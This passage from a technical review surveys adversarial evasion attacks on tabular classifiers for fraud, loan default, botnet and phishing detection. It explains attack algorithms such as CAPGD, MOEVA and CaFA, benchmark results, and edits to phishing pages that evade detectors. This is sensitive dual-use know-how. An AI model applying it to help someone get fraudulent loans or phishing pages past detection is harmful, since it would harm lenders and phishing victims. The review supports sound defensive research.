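| CCFD: 284,807 card payments, 0.17% fraud | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS: 590,540 online payments, 3.5% fraud | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
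| LCLD: 1,340,968 loans, 20% default | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov: 1,296,675 simulated card payments, 0.6% fraud | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD serves as a control. Its columns are anonymised mixtures of the original features and have no known rules, so filtering removes nothing.

The LCLD test set held about 26,800 loans, a fifth of a 10% sample. Filtering left 3.7 valid flips, or about one loan in 7,000. With the same model and budget, repair during the attack produced 2,071, and the mask raised this to 2,832, more than one loan in ten. Filtering left so few because the attack was bad at following the instalment formula, so a lender that relied on filtering would wrongly conclude that the model was almost impossible to fool.

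PR-AUC after filtering is equally misleading. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it is identical to the score before the attack, even though the filter rejected nearly every altered row. The program apparently restored the original rows, because otherwise it would have had almost nothing to score.

The mask increased the number of valid flips on LCLD from 2,071 to 2,832, even though a mask only removes options. An attacker without the mask could make all the same records by leaving the frozen columns alone, so the best unmasked attack must achieve at least 761 more flips than the search found. The paper's ratios suggest that the shortfall came from invalid records. With repair alone, 73.2% of flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same as the number found with the mask. The repair step on LCLD resets only the instalment, so the invalid flips broke some other rule, such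 as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask probably prevented this by freezing the columns involved.

The counts are therefore lower bounds on the valid flips available to each attacker, because a search can miss some.

However, Zeng and colleagues count any change of verdict, including changes that hurt the applicant, so these figures are not lower bounds on evasion. The attack pushes each row away from its true label, which makes defaulters look safe and good borrowers look risky. Four-fifths of the borrowers in LCLD repaid, and the paper doesn't count the two directions separately, so the number of defaulters who got past the model could be well below 2,832.

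On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model relies largely on columns a fraudster can't edit, such as internal risk features. The danger depends on how much a model relies on columns an attacker can change.

Even so, 4.3 is probably too low, because the attacker can never change a category, such as the type of payment card. The repair step sets the largest value in each group of one-hot columns to 1 and the rest to 0. A budget of 0.1 can only lower a 1 to 0.9 or raise a 0 to 0.1, so repair always restores the original category. On the same dataset, the cheap evasions that Kireev and colleagues found relied on switching a category, such as the device type, though their models were different.

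#### Trees, ensembles and defences

To compare all three kinds of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores. On LCLD, it flipped about 290 of XGBoost's predictions and about 2,800 for each of the other two models. They stress that the ranking of models depends on the protocol. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack and the lowest after filtering. But filtering largely restores the scores from before the attack, so the ranking after filtering probably reflects ordinary performance more than robustness. *FraudBench* has no results for XGBoost on its own with repair during the attack, which is the test a bank using boosted trees would need.

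XGBoost's ranking also depends on the attack. On CCFD, Square Attack left its PR-AUC at 0.774, while HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted labels, cut it to 0.002. The two figures may not be comparable, because HopSkipJump is designed to find the nearest row that the model classifies differently rather than to work within a fixed budget.

The defence tests used repair with a mask, except on CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained. The figures are PR-AUC under attack.

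| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with constraints. The gain on LCLD is large. A random ranking would score about 0.20 there, and 0.105 is close to the lowest possible score when a fifth of the cases are positive. The defended model scored 0.316, slightly more than the undefended model did before any attack. But it was trained against CAPGD, the same attack used to test it, and a different attack might lower its score more.

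Clipping resets any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean. An attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push one past that limit, so the failure of this defence is unsurprising. The ensemble's scores are harder to interpret because CAPGD can't calculate gradients through the XGBoost part. The CCFD results don't support a firm conclusion because the test set contained only about ten frauds and the scores varied widely between runs.

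### From a valid row to a real object

A row can satisfy every known rule and still describe no real object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the rows a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the objects those rows describe. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a row x = φ(z).

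Recovering an object from a row is much harder. The toy addresses `https://login.example/verify?id=7` and `https://login.example/verify?id=8` have the same length and the same counts, so they produce the same row. Some other rows correspond to no address. An attacker who has calculated an ideal row still has to find an object that produces that row or one close to it.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack:

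- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. A botnet operator can add packets but can't remove those that the bot needs.
- **Preserved function.** The altered object must still do its job, so a phishing page must still collect passwords. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the attacker runs a set of tests on both versions.
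- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Software can rarely check this.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any automatic clean-up before classification. If a mail filter strips unused parameters from addresses, a phisher gains nothing by adding them.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, fails the last of these. It added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions, and a simple check for unused permissions could remove those entries.

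Meeting these conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features. If T is the sequence of transformations and δ the intended change, the new object's row is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η is the side effect. Suppose a botnet operator wants to add 3,000 bytes to a connection. At 1,500 bytes per packet, this takes at least two more packets. The receiving machine may send acknowledgements, which add packets in the other direction, and the connection may last longer. These changes can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect in advance. A row that only just passes, with a score of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50, may therefore fail once the operator produces the traffic.

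In the loan example, the instalment falls as a side effect, and a known formula gives its new value. Repair can handle side effects like this, but others appear only when someone builds the object.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if the model misclassifies some row that satisfies the feature-space constraints. If such a row exists and the attacker can produce every allowed change exactly, a real attack must exist. The valid flips in *FraudBench* therefore show that attacks may be possible, but not that a borrower could carry them out. If no such row exists, the model is safe, provided the constraints don't exclude changes a real attacker could make. A distance budget usually does exclude some, because a criminal has no reason to stay within it.

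The difficulty of producing a real URL, loan application or set of connections that matches a manipulated record differs across the three domains. A phisher can calculate the address features of any candidate URL before registering a domain, so those features are easy to match. A borrower types the loan amount and purpose directly into a form, but the lender sets the rate and may ask for proof of income. Matching a record is probably hardest for botnets, because a row in CTU-13 adds up many connections and the operator may control only part of the traffic from an infected machine.

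Most tabular studies alter only feature values because a program that edits real objects works for only one kind of object. Simonetto and colleagues give this reason for their own approach, and add that editing real objects takes more computation. Pierazzi and colleagues built such a program for Android malware and tested it with 170,000 apps. It copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, together with whatever each piece needs to run. Since it only adds code, the malicious part keeps working. The altered apps evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, and each took minutes to make on average. This is good evidence that attackers can automate the step from altered feature values to real objects for software, but it doesn't show whether they can do so for loans or network traffic.

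### Why a small change can still stand out

A small change to a table can alter what a record means, as when an employed applicant becomes unemployed, so the distance budget that researchers often use is a poor substitute for plausibility. Even a change that leaves the applicant's risk the same can attract attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a slightly higher declared income that no longer fits the applicant's job or expenses. Of the 53 papers in their review, 23 focus on whether altered records are feasible and only one explicitly on plausibility.

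He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, measured how conspicuous altered rows are in four ways: their L2 distance from the original, the number of features changed, the size of each change relative to that feature's normal spread, and how well the changes fit the usual pattern of the data. They measured the last with Mahalanobis distance, √(d V⁻¹ dᵀ), where d is the change and V is the covariance matrix, to account for correlations between features.

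Suppose loan amount and instalment are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by 0.5 gives an L2 distance of 0.71 and a Mahalanobis distance of 0.51. Raising the amount by 0.5 and lowering the instalment by 0.5 gives the same L2 distance but a Mahalanobis distance of 3.16. With two features, the usual 5% outlier cut-off is 2.45, so only the second change counts as an outlier.

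He et al. ran five attacks from image research on four models and eleven datasets, none of which concerns phishing, lending or botnets. Three of the attacks, including PGD, limit how much any single feature can change. All or nearly all of the rows they altered were outliers on Adult, a dataset of census records, and all were outliers on COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants. The other two attacks, which try to minimize the total change, produced outliers 14% to 46% of the time on Adult and 6% to 51% on COMPAS.

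The near-100% outlier rates are partly due to a large perturbation budget, which let each feature change by up to 30% of its range. On a dataset of electricity prices, the same three attacks produced outliers only 60% to 88% of the time. The printed formula also measures the change itself, not the altered row's distance from the rest of the data, so a high outlier rate means that the changes were unusual but not necessarily that the resulting rows were.

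The number of changed features also matters. Most of the attacks against neural networks on Adult and COMPAS altered 72% to 99% of the numerical features and almost none of the categorical ones. Each change may be small, but an analyst who compares the new application with an earlier one would find most of the numbers different.

He and colleagues suggest trying Gower's distance, which handles mixed data by averaging a separate difference for each feature. The difference for a numeric feature is the change divided by the feature's range, and the difference for a categorical feature is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. Gower's distance avoids some of the distortion from one-hot encoding, but its basic form still gives a switch from employed to unemployed the same weight as a switch from one loan purpose to another.

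## How do researchers search for valid manipulations?

Checking every possible row would take too long, since 20 changeable columns with ten values each give 10^20 combinations. A search program therefore needs a way to choose which changes to try. Some programs use the model's internals to calculate which change would lower the score fastest. Others make random changes and keep the ones that look promising.

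### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack on models whose score changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. It tries to raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a row. For a critical-class row with score h(x), the usual loss is −ln h(x), so raising the loss lowers the score. For example, when the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.73, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

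The gradient of the loss, ∇l, has one entry for each column, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that column's value increased. PGD repeats the step

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η∇l(x_k)),

where x_k is the row after k steps and η is the step size. The program moves the row in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the row is now more than ε from the original, the projection P pulls it back to the edge of the budget. Some versions use only the sign of each gradient entry and ignore its size.

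This formula does not include constraints. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues used PGD on loan records that a neural network had classified as likely defaults. PGD got 22% of the records past the network, but none of the altered records was valid.

### Subtracting a penalty for each broken rule

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which they introduced in the same paper, replaces the loss with

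L(x) = l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω_i),

where y is the true label and ω_i is the i-th constraint. Each penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it. For an inequality a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b).

The toy address from the first section has a hostname of 13 characters and a total length of 33, so it satisfies the rule that a hostname is no longer than its URL, and the penalty is 0. If the program cuts the total length to 10 and leaves the hostname alone, the penalty is 3, before any rescaling. The gradient of the penalty then pushes the total length up and the hostname length down.

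The penalty for a rule of the form a = b is |a − b|. When a row needs to satisfy only one of two rules, its penalty is the smaller of the two rules' penalties. This also covers if-then rules. For example, "an address that contains 'http' must also contain a slash" means that the address either has no "http" or has a slash.

CPGD's weakness is that it combines the model's loss and the penalties for broken rules into a single score. If breaking a rule raises the loss by 3 and brings a penalty of 1, the score still rises by 2, so the program breaks the rule. On the loans, CPGD found rows that were valid and within budget for 62% of the originals and rows that fooled the network for 22%, but rows that did both for only 9.85%. If the two outcomes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 14%, which suggests that the two goals conflicted.

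On CTU-13, CPGD produced no valid rows. Simonetto and colleagues explain that each of the 360 constraints adds a term to the gradient, and these terms can point in different or even opposite directions.

CPGD did even worse in Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 tests, where it made no difference to any of five networks trained on LCLD. The step size may be part of the reason. With ten steps, as in these tests, the printed formula makes each step a tenth the size of the one before. If the gradients were of similar length, about 90% of the movement would come from the first step, and the later steps could hardly correct a bad one.

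### CAPGD and the loan row

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), from the 2024 paper, keeps the penalties and changes how the search moves.

The program starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it only when progress stalls. In a ten-step run, it checks progress after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check.

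Each step after the first also has momentum. The program calculates where an ordinary PGD step would lead, moves three-quarters of the way there, and adds a quarter of its previous move. If the last move lowered the loan amount by $1,600 and the new PGD step would lower it by $800, the program lowers it by 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 1,600 = $1,000. This keeps one misleading gradient from reversing the direction of the search.

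CAPGD then repairs violations of every rule of the form "feature = formula", such as the one for the instalment. The paper presents this as new, although the 2021 description of CPGD already included a repair step for some rules.

CAPGD runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. The second run may succeed when the first gets stuck among invalid rows.

The $10,000 loan from the previous section shows how an update and a repair work together. Suppose that loan amounts run from $0 to $40,000 and instalments from $0 to $1,600. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 makes the amount 0.25 and the $332.14 instalment about 0.208. The rate and term stay fixed. Let the budget ε be 0.05, and let the loss gradient, scaled to length 1, be −0.8 for the amount and −0.6 for the instalment, so the loss rises when either falls.

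1. The first step has size 2ε = 0.1. It changes the amount by −0.08 and the instalment by −0.06.
2. The row is now 0.1 from the original, twice the budget, so the projection halves both changes. The amount is $8,400 and the instalment $284.14.
3. The instalment formula gives $279.00 for an $8,400 loan on these terms. Repair replaces $284.14 with $279.00.

The repaired row is 0.052 from the original, slightly outside the budget, because CAPGD repairs the row after the projection. The next step can bring it back within the budget, and a final check rejects any row that is still too far away.

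CAPGD was far more successful than earlier gradient attacks. On phishing URLs, it cut TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, while CPGD cut it only to 91.9%. Across all models and datasets, CAPGD found valid evasions for 6,597 records that both CPGD and another gradient attack, LowProFool, missed. CPGD succeeded on 132 records and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of these too.

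The 2024 paper also tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. Without adaptive steps, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on URLs was 34.6% instead of 10.9%. Repair mattered only on LCLD, where TabNet's robust accuracy was 30.4% without it and 6.3% with it. This is probably because LCLD has equality constraints, such as the instalment formula. A gradient step can easily satisfy an inequality but will almost never satisfy an equality exactly.

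### Searching without gradients

MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 paper, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate rows, combines and alters them, and selects the best for the next round. It tries to make three numbers as small as possible:

- g₁(x) = h(x), the critical-class score
- g₂(x) = the distance from the original row
- g₃(x) = the sum of the constraint penalties

An attack succeeds if g₁ is below the classification threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is zero.

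The program starts with many copies of the original row. Starting with random rows worked less well in preliminary tests, probably because the original already satisfies every constraint. The program then pairs up rows and exchanges a block of columns between them, which is called crossover. Next, it randomly changes the columns that the attacker can alter, keeping each value within its bounds.

To choose which rows survive, MOEVA compares the three numbers without adding them together. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Take three invented candidates, with a threshold of 0.50:

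| Candidate | Score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

A dominates C, so MOEVA discards C first. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is valid but the classifier still flags it, while B evades the classifier but breaks a rule. MOEVA keeps both, and a later crossover might combine B's low score with A's valid columns. CPGD would reduce each candidate to a single total and could lose one of the two.

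In the 2024 tests, MOEVA ran for 100 generations of 100 new rows each, so it scored about 10,000 rows for every record it attacked. It also works on tree models because it doesn't need gradients.

In 2021, MOEVA succeeded against neural networks on 97.5% of loans and all botnet rows. Against random forests, it succeeded on 41.5% of loans, 31.9% of phishing URLs and 5.4% of botnet rows. Even when invalid rows counted, MOEVA got only 7.6% of botnet rows past the forest, so the constraints were not the main obstacle there. A forest's score changes only when a value crosses a threshold in one of its trees. Many small changes therefore leave the score unchanged and provide no information about what to try next. The low botnet success rate could reflect this search difficulty as much as real robustness.

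### Running both attacks

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record and then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed.

The 2024 experiment used the three datasets from the first section and WiDS, which records whether intensive-care patients survived. The budget was 0.5 throughout. The experiment tested five networks, none of which had a defence. TabTransformer and TabNet both use attention, which weights columns differently for each row. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, VIME first learns to fill in missing values, and STG learns to ignore some columns. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

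| Dataset | Network | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
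| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU-13 | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU-13 | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAA cut robust accuracy to 8.9–58.0% on URLs, 0.0–53.6% on loans and 5.3–63.8% on WiDS.

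On CTU-13, CAPGD achieved nothing, and neither did the earlier gradient attacks. MOEVA alone accounts for every success there.

STG was the hardest network to fool on both URLs and loans. It may rely on fewer columns than the others, which would give the attacker fewer useful columns to change, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

#### Why the two attacks succeed on different records

Whether CAPGD or MOEVA works better depends on the model. On LCLD, CAPGD left VIME with 2.6% robust accuracy and MOEVA left it with 24.1%, but CAPGD left TabTransformer with 27.1% and MOEVA left it with 10.7%. The experiment also tested BF*, which searches a graph of possible changes, as Kireev and colleagues' method does. Over the whole experiment, MOEVA succeeded on 953 records where the other two attacks failed, CAPGD on 477, and BF* on only 5.

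A program can use a gradient to work out how to change every column at once. This helps when evasion takes many small, coordinated changes, which random mutation would rarely produce together. But the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current row. Following it can lead to a region where every row breaks a rule, and it gives little information about jumps from one category to another. MOEVA can make such jumps, and it can keep a valid row while it explores riskier ones, but it needs many more trials.

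Running CAPGD before MOEVA, as CAA does, can also save time. With TabTransformer on URLs, CAA took 17 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 75. On CTU-13, CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA because the time spent on CAPGD was wasted.

#### How much a failed search proves

Even CAA misses some evasions. BF* did slightly better than CAA against STG on LCLD (53.0% to 53.6%, where lower is better). On CTU-13, a longer run of MOEVA defeated two networks that had partly or mostly withstood the standard run.

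The tests with different values of ε give further evidence of this. Raising ε from 1 to 5 doesn't remove any of the attacker's options, so a perfect search would do at least as well. Yet on LCLD, robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG and from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer. CAPGD's first step is 2ε, so with ε at 5 it starts with a step of 10 on features that range from 0 to 1. Such large early steps may explain why the search got worse.

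### Learning the rules from data

CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA require someone to write down the constraints first. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to find them in the training data.

CaFA looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows. For example, if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger one can't have the smaller instalment. The unrepaired row from the CAPGD example, an $8,400 loan with an instalment of $284.14, would break this rule if the training data contained an $8,500 loan with an instalment of $282.32. The row would pass if the nearest loan in the data were one for $8,600 with an instalment of $285.64. A denial constraint can therefore approximate the instalment formula even if no one knows it, but its precision depends on which loans are in the data.

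The program accepts a constraint if no more than 1% of the training data violate it. This prevents one badly recorded row from ruling out a useful constraint, but some real rows violate the accepted constraints.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this trade-off using completeness, the share of real test rows that satisfy all the learned rules, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken rows that violate at least one. They tested both on data about a bank's marketing calls, for which four true rules were already known.

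| Learned rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Rules from an older method, Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The largest set catches every broken row but also rejects 86% of real rows. The chosen set would still reject about one in nine real customers as impossible.

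The attack has two stages. The first, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. This lets it switch categories, which the repair step in *FraudBench* prevented. An optional extension runs TabPGD repeatedly and freezes the least useful feature after each run, which cut the number of changed features by up to half.

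In the second stage, a mathematical solver adjusts the row until it satisfies the learned rules. The solver may change only some of the columns, and the program looks for the smallest set that works, since fewer changes are less likely to reverse the classifier's new verdict. Simonetto and colleagues had also tried a solver after PGD, without success, but PGD's rows were much further from being valid.

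Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on the bank data, on census records and on a phishing dataset with ten features. On all three, CaFA produced more rows that both evaded an ordinary neural network and satisfied the learned rules than PGD, CPGD or MOEVA did. The comparison doesn't include CAPGD or CAA. The researchers also used the learned rules to judge success, so their results don't show how many of the rows could exist.

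CaFA casts doubt on an earlier claim that constraints protect models. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks on the phishing data succeeded 60% of the time under rules from Valiant's algorithm, and concluded that such rules make attacks much harder. CaFA reached 87.6% with the same kind of rules, so at least part of the apparent protection had come from a weaker search.

#### Eleven real pages

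Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether they could turn CaFA's rows into web pages. They took 11 recent phishing pages that their own classifier detected, calculated an evasive row for each, and tried to edit the page and its address by hand to match. They succeeded with six of the 11, and the edited pages looked the same as before.

The learned rules didn't help here, as a version of CaFA that ignored them and kept the number of changed features low did just as well. The rules covered simple facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not finer relations between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. Eleven pages are too few to give a reliable success rate.

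#### Pulling rows back with a diffusion model

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) presents CARDIFF, a method that alternates PGD steps with clean-up by a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy rows back into realistic ones. At each stage of the clean-up, CARDIFF also moves the row in the direction that reduces violations of the known constraints.

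On LCLD, CARDIFF's average violation, measured as the sum of squared errors over six rules, was 1.8, compared with 14.3 for CPGD and 157.8 for CAPGD. But CARDIFF caused fewer misclassifications than CAPGD, with the network's accuracy at 39.8% under CARDIFF and 30.8% under CAPGD.

These results don't establish that CARDIFF is a stronger attack. An average violation of 1.8 means that some rows still violated the constraints. The accuracy figures also appear to count invalid rows as successful attacks, so they aren't comparable with CAA's. CAPGD's very high violation is odd, since its repair step is supposed to satisfy equalities exactly. The method also needs constraints that change smoothly, which makes if-then rules difficult to handle.

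### When the attacker sees only the output

An attacker who can submit rows and see exact scores can estimate a gradient. They change one column slightly, check how the score moves, and repeat this for every column. With the 28 features of LCLD, one estimate takes at least 28 queries, and the attack needs a new estimate after each step. On a tree model, most of these small changes would not change the score.

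If the system returns only a verdict, the attacker can start from a row that already passes. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump move this row towards the one the attacker wants to submit while keeping the favourable verdict. Both come from image research, and Dyrmishi and colleagues describe versions adapted to fraud data.

A loan applicant gets too few tries for any of these methods. A transfer attack avoids most of the queries by running an attack such as CAPGD on a substitute model and submitting only the rows that fool it. The transfer rate is the share of those rows that also fool the target. Suppose 700 of 1,000 phishing rows fool the substitute, and 280 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 40%, but the attacker has succeeded with only 28% of the original rows. A hybrid attack starts with rows from the substitute and improves them with a few queries to the target.

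### What the literature tests

Dyrmishi and colleagues' review found 61 attacks in 53 studies: 32 black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. Gradient-based attacks are slightly less common than gradient-free ones, and 13 of the 19 adapt methods from image research.

The review also records which practical questions each study tests or builds into its attack.

| Question | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
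| Does the attack fool the model? | 53 |
| Do the altered rows obey at least some constraints? | 44 |
| Are the datasets suitable? | 30 |
| Does the attack work against a defence? | 19 |
| How much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Do the altered rows fool a different model? | 15 |
| Would the altered rows look plausible to an expert? | 11 |
| Do the altered rows keep their true label? | 6 |

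The figure of 44 overstates how careful researchers are, because only 28 studies handle relations between features, and only 13 of those also limit which features can change and what values they can take.

The low number for transfer is the most surprising, given that more than half of the attacks are black-box. Many of these black-box attacks assume the attacker can query the target as often as needed. Only one study, on credit scoring, measured success by the money the bank lost.

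About 15 other attacks train a neural network to generate evasive rows. Nearly all use generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A trained generator is fast, but its rows don't reliably satisfy the constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the rows from some generators violated constraints. In the one study that compared several generators, most did worse than the best gradient and search attacks.

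The review covers papers that propose new attacks, so it leaves out most work on defences. It also excludes attacks that edit the real object before a program extracts its features, such as Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors. Its counts are therefore weak evidence of how often researchers build real manipulated objects. Only 21 of the 61 attacks it does include have public code, so other teams would have trouble checking many of them.

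## How do phishing URL detectors fare?

A phisher can edit a page or its address, so researchers have often tested phishing detectors on real altered pages as well as altered rows of data. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) lists 14 earlier studies of attacks on these detectors, six of which changed the page or address itself. In *SpacePhish* and its extension, some attacks evaded detection almost completely, while others made pages easier to catch.

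### Who controls the features

The detectors in *SpacePhish* use 57 features. The paper divides them into 35 URL features and 22 page features, but nine of the URL features describe outside records or the server and not the address itself. Judging by the features' names, a division by control looks like this:

| Group | Features | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the address | 26 | Length, hyphens, sensitive words | The phisher |
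| Content of the page | 22 | Links to other sites, hidden fields, login form | The phisher, as long as the page still fools people |
| Outside records and server data | 9 | Domain age, DNS records, certificate, page rank | Mostly registrars, search engines and other third parties |

Phishers write their own URLs, so they can easily change the text. They can't make a newly registered domain older or directly set a page's search rank. Certificates are easier to get. Some authorities issue them free within minutes to anyone who controls a domain, so having one is weak evidence that a site is legitimate.

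A phisher can take advantage of a URL shortening service's good reputation, because a detector that doesn't follow the redirect looks up the service's domain instead of the phisher's. To model this, Apruzzese and colleagues set seven of the nine columns that rely on outside sources to the value most typical of legitimate sites. But a shortened link also raises suspicion, because one column records whether the address belongs to a known shortening service, and the page's own images and scripts seem to come from a different site.

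The phisher also writes the page, but a victim has to believe that it belongs to the bank and find somewhere to type a password. Removing the logo and the login form might get the page past a classifier, but the page would then be useless. The phisher still has considerable freedom, since distracted people overlook small flaws. A browser also displays only part of a page's code, so the phisher can change the rest without any visible effect, although a detector may count every element.

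### Substituting values in the row

In *Adversarial Sampling Attacks Against Phishing Detection* (2019), Hossein Shirazi and colleagues changed the feature values in the dataset's rows without altering the phishing pages themselves. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), their attacker has partial knowledge of the detector and tries all possible combinations of feature values.

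Trying every combination is feasible when each feature has only a few values. *SpacePhish*, for example, uses features that range from −1, typical of legitimate sites, to 1, typical of phishing, and many take only two or three values. Ten features with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

Coarse values also mean that an edit can leave a feature unchanged or move it from one extreme to the other. An address shorter than 53 characters gets −1 for length, and a longer one gets 1. Removing `?id=7` from the 33-character toy address `https://login.example/verify?id=7` has no effect on this feature, but cutting an address from 60 characters to 50 changes it from 1 to −1.

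Shirazi and colleagues used four public datasets and repeated their experiment ten times, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider too few runs for precise statistical tests. The survey calls the attack more realistic because it covers the features that leading classifiers use, such as a website's reputation. But including reputation seems to make the attack less realistic, because a phisher can't simply choose it. Some of the rows that fooled a classifier may therefore not match any real page.

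### Changing the page, the row or the model's input

*SpacePhish* compares attacks at different points on the way from page to verdict:

| Attack | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap page edit | The address, the page's code or both | A rough idea of the features |
| Informed page edit | The same things, adjusted to the detector's thresholds | Exact knowledge of how the detector computes some features |
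| Preprocessing change | Values in the row, before consistency checks | Write access to the detector |
| In-model change | Values in the row, after those checks | Write access deeper inside the detector |

Each attack has three versions, for URL features, page features or both, which makes 12 in total. None of the attackers can see the detector's verdicts. They alter the address with a shortening service, and they alter the page by either adding 50 invisible links to the phisher's own site or rewriting the existing links so that the detector doesn't count them.

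The first of these page edits lowers the share of links that lead to other sites. If 40 of a page's 50 links are external, adding 50 internal links lowers the share from 80% to 40%. But the added links lead nowhere, which another feature counts as a sign of phishing. Pierazzi and colleagues describe side effects of this kind.

Apruzzese and colleagues trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of model type, feature set and dataset. The models were logistic regression, random forests and convolutional neural networks, which look for local patterns in their input. Each detector used the URL features, the page features or all 57 features. One dataset, δPhish, had 1,012 phishing and 5,511 legitimate pages. The other was a sample of 2,000 phishing and 2,000 legitimate pages from a collection called Zenodo. The researchers trained each detector 50 times on different random splits of the data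 and based their attacks on 100 phishing pages from each dataset.

#### What the cheap edits achieved

On δPhish, editing both the address and the page cut the recall of logistic regression with all the features from 86% to 36%, and that of the forest and the neural network from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, the edits also defeated logistic regression, but had only a small effect on the neural network and no statistically significant effect on the forest (p = 0.22).

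The paper's abstract gives the loss from realistic attacks as 3–10%. That range matches the results for forests that used only page features, which lost 10% on δPhish and 3% on Zenodo, but it excludes the much larger losses for logistic regression.

One of the attacker's edits, shortening the links, helped the defender. On δPhish, a forest that used only URL features caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% after this edit. The feature for shortening services may explain the increase. An attacker who can't see the classifier's output wouldn't know that the edit had made detection more likely.

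The repeated runs may understate how effective the attacks are. *SpacePhish* says the runs used different phishing pages, but its later extension says the researchers chose the 100 pages in the first run and reused them in later runs. If they did reuse them, many of the later models would have trained on the original versions of the altered pages they had to recognise.

#### How much access to the detector matters

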